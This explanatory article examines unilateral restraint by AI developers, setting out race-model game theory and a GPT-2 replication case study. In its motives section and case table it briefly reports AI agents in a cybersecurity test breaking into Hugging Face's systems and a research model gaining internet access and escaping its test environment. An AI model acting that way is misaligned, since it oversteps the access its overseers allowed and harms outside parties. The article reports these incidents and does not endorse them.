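# Unilateral restraint by AI developers and whether rivals exploited it

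## Kinds of restraint and the cases examined

Unilateral restraint in artificial intelligence is a developer's choice to delay or limit research, training, release or access when no law requires it and no rival has agreed to do the same. The practice is about as old as modern language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. In February 2019 the research organisation OpenAI announced one such model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version for nine months because it feared misuse. Developers have since held back chatbots, image generators and, in 2026, training itself. Critics and company executives have worried that a developer who waits alone will lose its place to one who does not. A rival may change its conduct because of the restraint and gain by it (exploitation), get ahead on a course it would have followed anyway (overtaking),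 or see the restraint and adopt something similar (matching). Telling these apart requires knowing what the developer held back and at what stage.

Three companies account for the main cases. OpenAI, which began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit, makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Google ran two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023; its current models are called Gemini. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and all seven of its founders had worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-author of the announcement, had both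 come to OpenAI from Google Brain. Some of the same people have therefore faced the decision to hold back at more than one company.

### From pretraining to release

A language model starts as a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that encode nothing useful. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model at a simple task. GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and is small by present standards, was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of development.

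Further training turns the raw model into something people can use. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code, so a model in training may have tools and, if the developer has made a mistake, internet access. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counts such training runs among its highest-risk work. In 2019, nobody had reason to worry about what GPT-2 might do during training.

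A developer's own staff use a model before the public does. They test it for dangerous abilities and use it for coding and experiments, including those that lead to its successor. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and the generative-AI supply chain, points out that a company can also build a model into its own services, such as a search engine, without offering outsiders the model itself. The research use has become the more important of the two. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late 2026 Anthropic considered that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

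Release also has degrees, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six, from most closed to most open. The first is the fully closed system, whose existence the developer may keep secret. The second is gradual or staged release. The third is hosted access, which lets people use the model through a website or app while it runs on the developer's machines. The fourth is an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send requests to the model. The fifth is downloadable weights, and the sixth is full openness, with training data and code published too. Greater openness makes outside research and audits easier but misuse harder to control.

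### Where a developer can hold back

The first kind of restraint is withholding knowledge, meaning the paper, code and data others could use to rebuild a model. In February 2019, OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 and a much smaller version of the model, but did not release the dataset or training code.

It also withheld the large model's weights. This is a separate decision, because a company can describe a model in detail or sell access to it without releasing the weights. Nobody can reliably recall weights once others have copied them. Solaiman notes that people who download a model can more easily disable its safety controls, whereas a company that hosts the model can monitor its users and cut them off.

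A developer that keeps its weights private must still decide whether to offer a public product. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, for nearly two years before opening a chatbot based on it to the public. A developer may instead choose gated access, which limits use to approved users or partners. Anthropic did this with the first Claude and again in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which partners used to find and close security flaws, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported. A developer can also restrict access to only some of a model's abilities. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, it planned to reserve the most advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

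In a staged release, the developer puts such limits on a timetable, publishing successively larger versions of a model and using the time between them to study misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes this approach, drawing on OpenAI's experience with GPT-2.

Restrictions on a developer's own use of its models are newer. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Alignment research (work on making models behave as their developers intend) and security work are exempt, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI had briefly gone further that September, when it suspended both RL training and internal inference (running models it had already trained). It resumed both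 on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The last kind of restraint concerns the training run itself, where headlines conflate two different acts. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. Anthropic delayed pretraining, so its model did not yet exist. Neither company stopped all its research. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls after its first pause, and Anthropic continued smaller internal experiments.

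### What each choice costs

A company that withholds a release can still use the model to write code and build the next one, though it may lose customers and public credit to rivals. Its lead over its closest rival, measured in capability or months, need not shrink. It might even grow for a while, since rivals learn less from a model they cannot query. Lost revenue can reduce that lead later, because training the next model takes a great deal of money. Amodei has complained of "costly delays" in launching models both inside Anthropic and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

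A developer that delays a training run goes without the model, and whatever its staff would have built with it, for as long as the delay lasts. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's smaller experiments would recover some of the lost time, but by his account far from all of it. The 14-day rule falls somewhere between these cases. It lets Anthropic use a new model for other purposes immediately, but not to speed up work on the next model for the first two weeks.

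Each kind of restraint gives rivals a different opportunity. If a developer withholds a product, a rival can win the customers. If it withholds weights, someone else can publish a comparable model and attract the researchers and programmers who want one. Withholding a paper or code delays imitators only until they work out the method. OpenAI conceded in its first GPT-2 announcement that some researchers could already reproduce its results. Halting training or internal research most directly lets a rival pull ahead in capability, whatever happens in the market.

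### Motives, and why to check them

Developers usually give safety as their reason for restraint, but they have feared different things. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam. In July 2026, AI agents running one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by August OpenAI also feared what its own models might do. When Anthropic postponed pretraining, it was partly worried about theft. It said in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it wanted stronger protection for its model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Such protection is a safety measure if the thief would misuse the model, but it also serves the company's business interests if the thief is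 a competitor.

Other motives can produce behaviour that looks the same from outside. A well-known company may hold back a chatbot that invents facts or insults people to avoid embarrassment, even if the chatbot would do little harm. It may have commercial reasons, such as guarding a method, protecting an existing product or waiting until the new one is good enough to sell. Or it may lack the compute, the specialised computing capacity that models need, to serve a large model to millions of people, whatever it thinks of the risks. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse together as reasons for withholding the components that allow replication.

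The difference matters when judging who gained. If a company lacked the chips to launch, a rival that launched first did not take advantage of the company's caution, because the company would have been late anyway.

Anthropic's postponed training run shows how little evidence of restraint outsiders may have. Tech Trenches, a hostile commentator, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The same post accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. This warning is better evidence of a real cost than an essay by the chief executive, although companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

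In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A leading company stands to gain more from industry-wide rules that preserve its lead than from stopping alone, so Karpf's point weighs more against Amodei's proposals for the industry than against Anthropic's own delay.

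OpenAI may not have had much choice. A developer whose agents have escaped a test environment has to repair the environment, and some work must stop during the repair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related remark about Anthropic, that circumstances sometimes constrain its choices in ways that are not obvious. Still, the government does not appear to have ordered OpenAI's summer delay. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold after the first two-week pause had ended, while it gathered more evidence about how its models behaved, which seems to go beyond repair work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts Anthropic's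 delay, which the company called proactive, with OpenAI's September pause, which followed a breach.

A company's conduct during a delay is often better evidence of its reasons than its announcement. In autumn 2019, for instance, OpenAI kept to its timetable for GPT-2 even though others had already released larger language models, explaining that it wanted to give the field a complete test case of staged release. Fear of misuse alone would hardly account for keeping to the timetable, but the company had called the decision an experiment from the beginning.

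### The cases

The table gives the reasons in the developers' own terms. Most periods start when the developer announced the model or the restriction. The periods for Claude and Claude Mythos start earlier, when Anthropic had a model it could have released, so they depend on Anthropic's account.

| Case | What the developer withheld | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Weights of the larger versions | Nine months, February to November 2019 | OpenAI feared deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and wanted to test new publication norms |
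| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Weights; API access without approval | Approval required from June 2020 to November 2021; weights never published | Easier control of misuse through an API; revenue to pay for research |
| DALL·E 2 (OpenAI), an image generator | Weights; access without a waiting list | Waiting list from April to September 2022; weights never published | Time to study misuse and improve safeguards |
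| Imagen (Google), an image generator | Code and any public access | About a year from May 2022, until Google began offering it to cloud customers | Misuse, and social biases in the training data |
| LaMDA (Google) | A public chatbot | May 2021 to March 2023, apart from a restricted demonstration in 2022 | False, biased or unsafe answers; later also the risk to Google's reputation |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Any release, then access without approval | From 2022 to March 2023 for the first approved customers; to July 2023 for the general public | Safety research first; reluctance to speed up a race |
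| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | General release; partners had access | Four months, February to June 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which partners could use to repair their systems first |
| RL training (OpenAI), summer 2026 | RL on models meant for deployment; the largest planned RL run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible critical cyber capability |
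| RL training and internal inference (OpenAI), autumn 2026 | Training and internal running of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error |
| Pretraining (Anthropic) | The start of pretraining for the next generation of models | At least six weeks, November 2026 to January 2027 | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |
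| New frontier models (Anthropic), announced November 2026 | General release; use in research to improve later models | Release until misuse classifiers improve; research use for 14 days after training | Preventing misuse; a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

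## What race models predict when one developer holds back, and how to test it

A developer deciding whether to pause has to guess what its rivals will do in the meantime. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, a company that pauses alone may lose years of progress and drop out of the leading group without making anybody safer. Either prediction, the company's loss or the lack of any safety gain, could come true without the other. Economists and philosophers have tried to find out when each holds by building race models, in which developers compete for a prize and safety precautions slow them down.

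### How much safety a lead can pay for

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the race model that many later ones extend or dispute. Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which the model assumes will be powerful enough to make finishing first very valuable. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

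Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team does not care who builds the AI when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D (Armstrong and colleagues write the lead as Δ). The leader chooses safety s. To win, the rival must cut its own precautions until its score is the higher one, which means going below s − D. It then expects a payoff of just under s − D, because that is the probability that its less careful AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects s(1 − e): the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival gets 1 − e when it does. Undercutting therefore pays when

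s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can choose any safety level up to min(1, D/e), where D is its lead and e is the enmity between the developers, before the rival gains by undercutting it. A longer lead raises this limit because the rival would have to take a larger risk to close the gap. Lower enmity raises it because the rival minds losing less.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, which makes the limit 0.4. The table shows the rival's options for four levels of the leader's caution.

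| Leader's safety | Rival's payoff if it lets the leader win | Rival's payoff if it undercuts | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | Just under 0.1 | Let the leader win |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Just under 0.2 | Let the leader win |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Just under 0.4 | Undercut |
| 1 | 0.5 | Just under 0.8 | Undercut |

The leader can raise its caution to 0.4 and still win, which makes its AI more likely to work. If it insists on 0.6, the rival drops to just under 0.4 and wins. The chance of disaster is then slightly over 0.6, about the same as if the leader had stayed at 0.4 and won, but the leader's expected payoff has halved, from 0.4 to about 0.2. Both of the gloomy predictions come true in this case. The leader would rather cut its precautions to just under 0.6 and win, but then the rival cuts again, and so on until the leader is back at 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues call this a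 ratchet effect, or race to the bottom.

The more surprising result is in the bottom row of the table, where the leader commits itself to total safety and keeps to it. The rival wins, but it needs to lower its safety level only to just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls to little more than 0.2. The leader still expects a payoff of about 0.4, the same as if it had won with a safety level of 0.4. (With a lead of only 0.1, it would do better by committing itself than by winning, with a payoff of about 0.45 against 0.2.) Armstrong and colleagues do not consider such a binding commitment, because they look only for stable points, at which no team wants to change its choice. The result also depends on the generous assumption that the rival takes no more risk than it needs to win. But it shows that a developer can lose the race and still leave the world safer, provided that it keeps fully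 to its commitment.

To calculate the average risk across races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the risk is lower. With µ = 1, maximum enmity, and teams that know each other's capabilities, their formulas give a disaster in two out of three races between two teams and five out of six races among five teams. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, the risk falls to one in two, because a leader can't react to a close rival without knowing the rival is close.

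The race also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and shows that an average team's expected payoff is proportional to the expected level of safety. In the two-team race with known capabilities, each team's expected payoff is one sixth, compared with one half if both had taken full precautions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a starker version of this result for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

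The original model leaves out features that matter when applying it to real companies. It has one finish line, and every team chooses its precautions only once. Armstrong and colleagues list uncertain knowledge of capabilities, differing levels of enmity between teams, and choices that unfold over time as possible refinements. Restraint in their model also always slows the team that practices it, which fits halting a training run much better than withholding a chatbot from release.

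### Conditions under which restraint goes unpunished

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be as careful as it likes once its lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out broader conditions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable investment in responsible development, and as defecting if it does not. That investment includes being willing to delay a system's release until the company has established that the system is safe enough.

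Each company faces four possible payoffs. It gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. If p is the probability that the other company cooperates, cooperating is rational when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The same condition can be written as p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). On the left is what the company gains by joining a careful rival instead of taking advantage of it, and on the right is what it loses by being careful alone, each weighted by its probability. Askell and colleagues draw five factors from the inequality that favour cooperation:

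- High trust: the company thinks it likely that others will cooperate (a high p).
- Shared upside: both do well if both cooperate (a high a).
- Low exposure: cooperating alone costs little (b is not too bad).
- Low advantage: there is little to gain by defecting against a cooperator (a low c).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both defect (a low d).

Low exposure matters most to a developer planning to hold back alone. With invented payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, a company should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to cooperate. If lower exposure raises the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 0.8, a chance of just over one in six that the rival will cooperate is enough. If a company does at least as well by cooperating alone as it would if both defected, it risks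 nothing by going first.

In the payoff table, both companies choose at once, but rivals can see a public pause before they choose. Askell and colleagues note that trust is more demanding in such a sequence, because it requires that the rival be likely to cooperate if the company does and unlikely to if it does not. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, since companies can reward restraint and retaliate when it is not returned. Cooperation is harder when the race is close, because each company then has more to gain by letting its rival be careful alone.

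They also doubt that being first is worth as much as race models assume. A company that enters a market later can free-ride on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulations to become clearer. The race may also have no end point, only a continual effort to stay ahead, in which case a developer that loses a month can still catch up. They say their own analysis covers one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

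How long a leader can wait depends partly on the size of its lead, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats as time available for delay. The paper uses estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The group estimates that the rival, which must be progressing more slowly, would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stopped advancing. The leading country could therefore delay for about a year before losing its lead. A single company would have much less time if, as Amodei says, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

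### Race models in which rivals slow down too

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a rival responds to the leader's caution by either doing nothing or cutting its own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a more hopeful result by removing the finish line and letting firms react to each other. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

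The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. When the danger is low, racing is stable, and no stable arrangement keeps the two firms at the pace of safety research. When the danger is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example from this middle range. The leader starts at a capability of 0.20, level with safety research, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader slows to the speed of safety research while the follower runs at full speed until it catches up. If the follower then slows too, both firms stay safe for good. If the follower keeps racing and the leader resumes racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits,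 about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start, so slowing down is a mistake against that rival.

In both versions, the follower moves at full speed while the leader slows down, until it catches up. This happens even when everything goes well, so someone who looked only at that period would conclude that the follower was exploiting the leader's caution, and might be wrong.

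Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In Armstrong's model, teams that know less about each other take fewer risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a delay before outsiders can see what a firm has built makes restraint harder to sustain in the middle range, because a firm can secretly build a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so news of a close competitor only makes them take more risks, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by racing. The prospect of that response gives both firms a reason to hold back.

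Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what three laboratories would do if one of them slowed down. They are racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline scenario, each puts half its computing capacity into making models more capable, they finish in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff would extend the time to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and presents them as a scenario, so the direction of the results deserves more attention than their size.

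If one of the three laboratories slows slightly, the response of the other two depends on how large the commercial prize is relative to what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is more than three times as large, they also slow, because their odds have improved and a laboratory that already expects a good part of a large prize gains proportionally less from another month's head start. If the prize is less than three times as large, they speed up. In Gan's baseline it is exactly three times as large, so a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals. If one laboratory slows to the pace the common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way, and the world benefits much less than if the rule had bound all three.

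Restraint can also be stable when a rival ignores it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about states rather than companies, models two powers that can each pause or race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant work). In the model, a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. Depending on the size of the lead and how bad a catastrophe would be, both states pause, both race, or each pauses only if it trusts the other to. In the fourth case, called Subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance of getting ahead. Both states are most likely to race when they are nearly level.

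There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and that participants responded to an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own. These findings have conflicting implications for a leader considering restraint, because its follower is the player most tempted to cut corners, but a safe move gives that follower less to retaliate against. The participants had no investors or payroll to consider, and a company's board may well weigh these choices differently.

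### Three questions for every case

Between them, the race models allow almost any reaction to restraint, so only the record of a particular case can show which one occurred. Three questions sort the possibilities:

1. Did a rival advance after the developer held back?
2. Did the rival change course because of the restraint?
3. Did the restrained developer lose position, and did it then give up its restraint?

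Exploitation and overtaking both put a rival ahead, but a rival exploits restraint only if it changes course in response and gains from the change. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the rival that drops its safety to just under 0.4 is a pure example of exploitation, because it would not have challenged the leader had the leader been less careful. A rival matches restraint if it responds by adopting similar restraint. A rival that had already planned its own delay has not matched, even if the two announcements fall in the same week. One episode can include all three, since different rivals may react differently.

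Exploitation and overtaking may look the same to the developer that waited, because another developer is now ahead either way. But the difference matters when deciding whether restraint is worthwhile. A developer that is only overtaken has fallen behind, but its restraint has not made rivals faster or more reckless. If rivals exploit the restraint by speeding up or taking more risks, they can undo the good it was supposed to do. The common warning that rivals will rush to fill the gap is a claim about exploitation, so examples of overtaking do not support it.

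It is hardest to establish whether a rival changed course, because that requires knowing what it would otherwise have done. The best evidence is a dated plan from before the restraint, compared with what the rival then did. Without such a plan, a sudden change in the rival's budget, hiring or release schedule suggests that it changed course, particularly if its staff later explain the change. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a company that launches first has good reason to say it had always meant to launch then, and the company it beat may prefer to attribute its delay to ethical concerns rather than engineering problems.

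The question about position and persistence tests the ratchet theory, in which a restrained developer falls behind, notices, and drops its restraint. A restriction that ends on the date the developer announced does not count as dropping it. A developer may also drop its restraint because it believes a rival is about to exploit that restraint, even if none has. Some developers may lose ground and keep their restraint, as the leading state does in Subversion if it has bad luck.

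### Why a release soon after a pause proves little

AI models take months to make, which makes the most natural way to answer the question about a rival's course unreliable. An example with two invented companies, Alder and Birch, illustrates the problem.

- In November, Birch begins pretraining a new model.
- In February, it finishes pretraining and moves on to reinforcement learning and safety tests.
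- In early May, it fixes the release for 20 June.
- On 1 June, Alder announces that it is pausing its own training.
- On 20 June, Birch releases its model, which beats Alder's best.

Birch took the lead nineteen days after Alder paused, but it had finished pretraining its model almost four months before Alder announced the pause. Birch would have released an equally good model on the same day if Alder had never paused, so this is a case of overtaking, not of exploiting the pause.

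Birch could still have changed a few things in June, such as the price, the number of people with access or the number of safety tests it completed. If it had originally chosen 4 July and launched two weeks earlier to catch Alder's impatient customers, that would be exploitation. But the release would look the same from outside, and an observer would need the schedule from May to tell the difference.

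A bigger reaction would take longer to appear. If Birch responded to the pause by enlarging its next training run, outsiders might not see the result until the following spring, so the lack of a visible reaction over the summer would not show that Birch had ignored Alder's decision. By spring, Alder would probably have resumed training, other companies would have released new models, and it would be hard to say how much of Birch's progress was due to the pause.

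Alder's loss is just as slow to appear. Its customers keep using the model it trained the year before, so its position may look secure throughout the pause. Alder falls behind later, when it would have released the model from the halted run. July is therefore too early for Alder to conclude that its restraint hasn't harmed it.

Fudenberg and Koh include a delay of this kind in one version of their race. Each firm's models become public only after a fixed lag, so rivals can see only what the firm had built one lag earlier. With a lag of seven months, a release in June shows how far Birch had got by the previous November.

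How soon a rival could react depends on what the developer held back and what the rival had ready. A company with a finished chatbot can launch it within days of learning that a competitor is keeping one private. Hiring the competitor's disappointed researchers takes weeks or months, and rebuilding a withheld model takes time, data and computing capacity. A quick launch may therefore be a reaction to a competitor's restraint, but a newly trained frontier model released just as quickly almost certainly is not.

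## How outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 while OpenAI held it back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of the four versions it had trained. By the time it released the largest in November, two students had released their own copy, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI studied the effects of its delay and several of the people who rebuilt GPT-2 explained why they did so.

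### Nine months in four steps

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it published the second version. OpenAI feared misuse such as fake news, impersonation and spam, which seemed more likely with the larger versions because they wrote coherent text more reliably. The dates and sizes below come from a report by Solaiman and colleagues, which OpenAI published in August and updated in November. OpenAI's earliest posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the same models.

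| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a better detector |

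Between releases, four institutions studied the larger versions under non-commercial agreements. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after further training on a specialised subject. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them, but OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

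### What OpenAI measured during the delay

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain asked people to judge news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group found the stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which of the model's stories to show, which probably raised its score.

Their follow-up study removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Software then stripped out stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined score, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91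 for the full model.

The gap between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited this result in November as a reason to release the full model. The result was weak support for the decision because every story covered the same subject. The full model also earned more perfect scores, 19 against 14.

Software could usually recognise GPT-2's text, but not reliably enough to moderate a website. In a test where half the samples were human and guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, a simple detector based on word frequencies classified 88 per cent correctly when the rest came from the smallest model and 74 per cent when they came from the largest. The detector that OpenAI released in November reached about 95 per cent on the largest model, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent.

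Suppose one post in 100 is synthetic and the detector misclassifies 5 per cent of both synthetic and human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues found some people discussing misuse and attributed this to the publicity in February, but these people showed little technical skill. OpenAI saw no large-scale misuse, though it admitted it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could be used to produce propaganda. They trained copies of it further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, and each copy then wrote propaganda that mostly kept to its ideology.

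The lack of visible misuse is hard to attribute to the delay, since the smaller versions were already public and people seemed to be doing little harm with them. Clark (2024), who was OpenAI's policy director at the time, wrote five years later in *Import AI 375* that every misuse on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study the model but probably prevented little harm.

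### What it took to rebuild the model

Outsiders knew enough to start rebuilding GPT-2 without its weights, training code or data. The model was a transformer, a neural network design that language researchers already used widely, and OpenAI had disclosed its size. OpenAI had also said that the training text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, and anyone could collect similar pages. Outsiders lacked some details of how OpenAI had cleaned the text and set up the training, and most also lacked the computing power.

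Google supplied that power to at least two groups through a programme that gave researchers free use of its AI chips. One of them was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with a transformer before. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about a week. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that the project had taken 200 hours of his time and €600 to €800 of his own money. On 6 June he said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

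Leahy had guessed at the missing training details, and his copy turned out much weaker than the original. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. On a standard test called LAMBADA, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and Leahy's model 109, according to his *Addendum*. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released, though he believed he had found the faults and that they would be easy to fix.

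On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release his model. He had talked for an hour with Clark and two other OpenAI employees, who did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, did. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers would then need to be able to delay a release without others punishing them for it. Leahy still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself, and he called his decision mostly symbolic. By then he knew how weak his copy was, so he gave up less by withholding it than someone with a working copy would have.

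Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did have a working one. They had no experience of language modelling either. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, described how they built it:

1. They took a public archive of Reddit posts and collected the pages linked in posts with more than three upvotes.
2. They removed Wikipedia, text in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents.
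3. They borrowed the code of Grover, a model of the same design from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and adapted it to GPT-2's training task. They left most of Grover's settings as they were.
4. They trained the model from scratch with about $50,000 worth of Google's computing time.

In the outsiders' own tests, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. They published its weights in August, after OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI therefore kept a model of GPT-2's full size from the public for about six months instead of nine.

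Leahy and the Brown students had similar experience and the same source of computing power. The most obvious difference is that the students started from working code, which the Grover team had published while restricting access to its largest model. Training code is evidently a large part of what an imitator needs, so a developer that publishes it but withholds the weights delays imitators for only a limited time.

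The time also gets shorter as computing gets cheaper and methods improve. Clark conservatively assumed that GPT-2 cost $100,000 to train in 2019 and estimated that the same training would cost about $250 by 2024.

### Larger models from better-equipped laboratories

In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which it did not name. None had yet publicly released a full-size model. The true number of groups may have been higher, because laboratories seldom discuss unpublished work. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had largely failed to learn how far other replication efforts had progressed. They urged laboratories to talk to each other more, since the effect of withholding a model depends on what others are about to publish.

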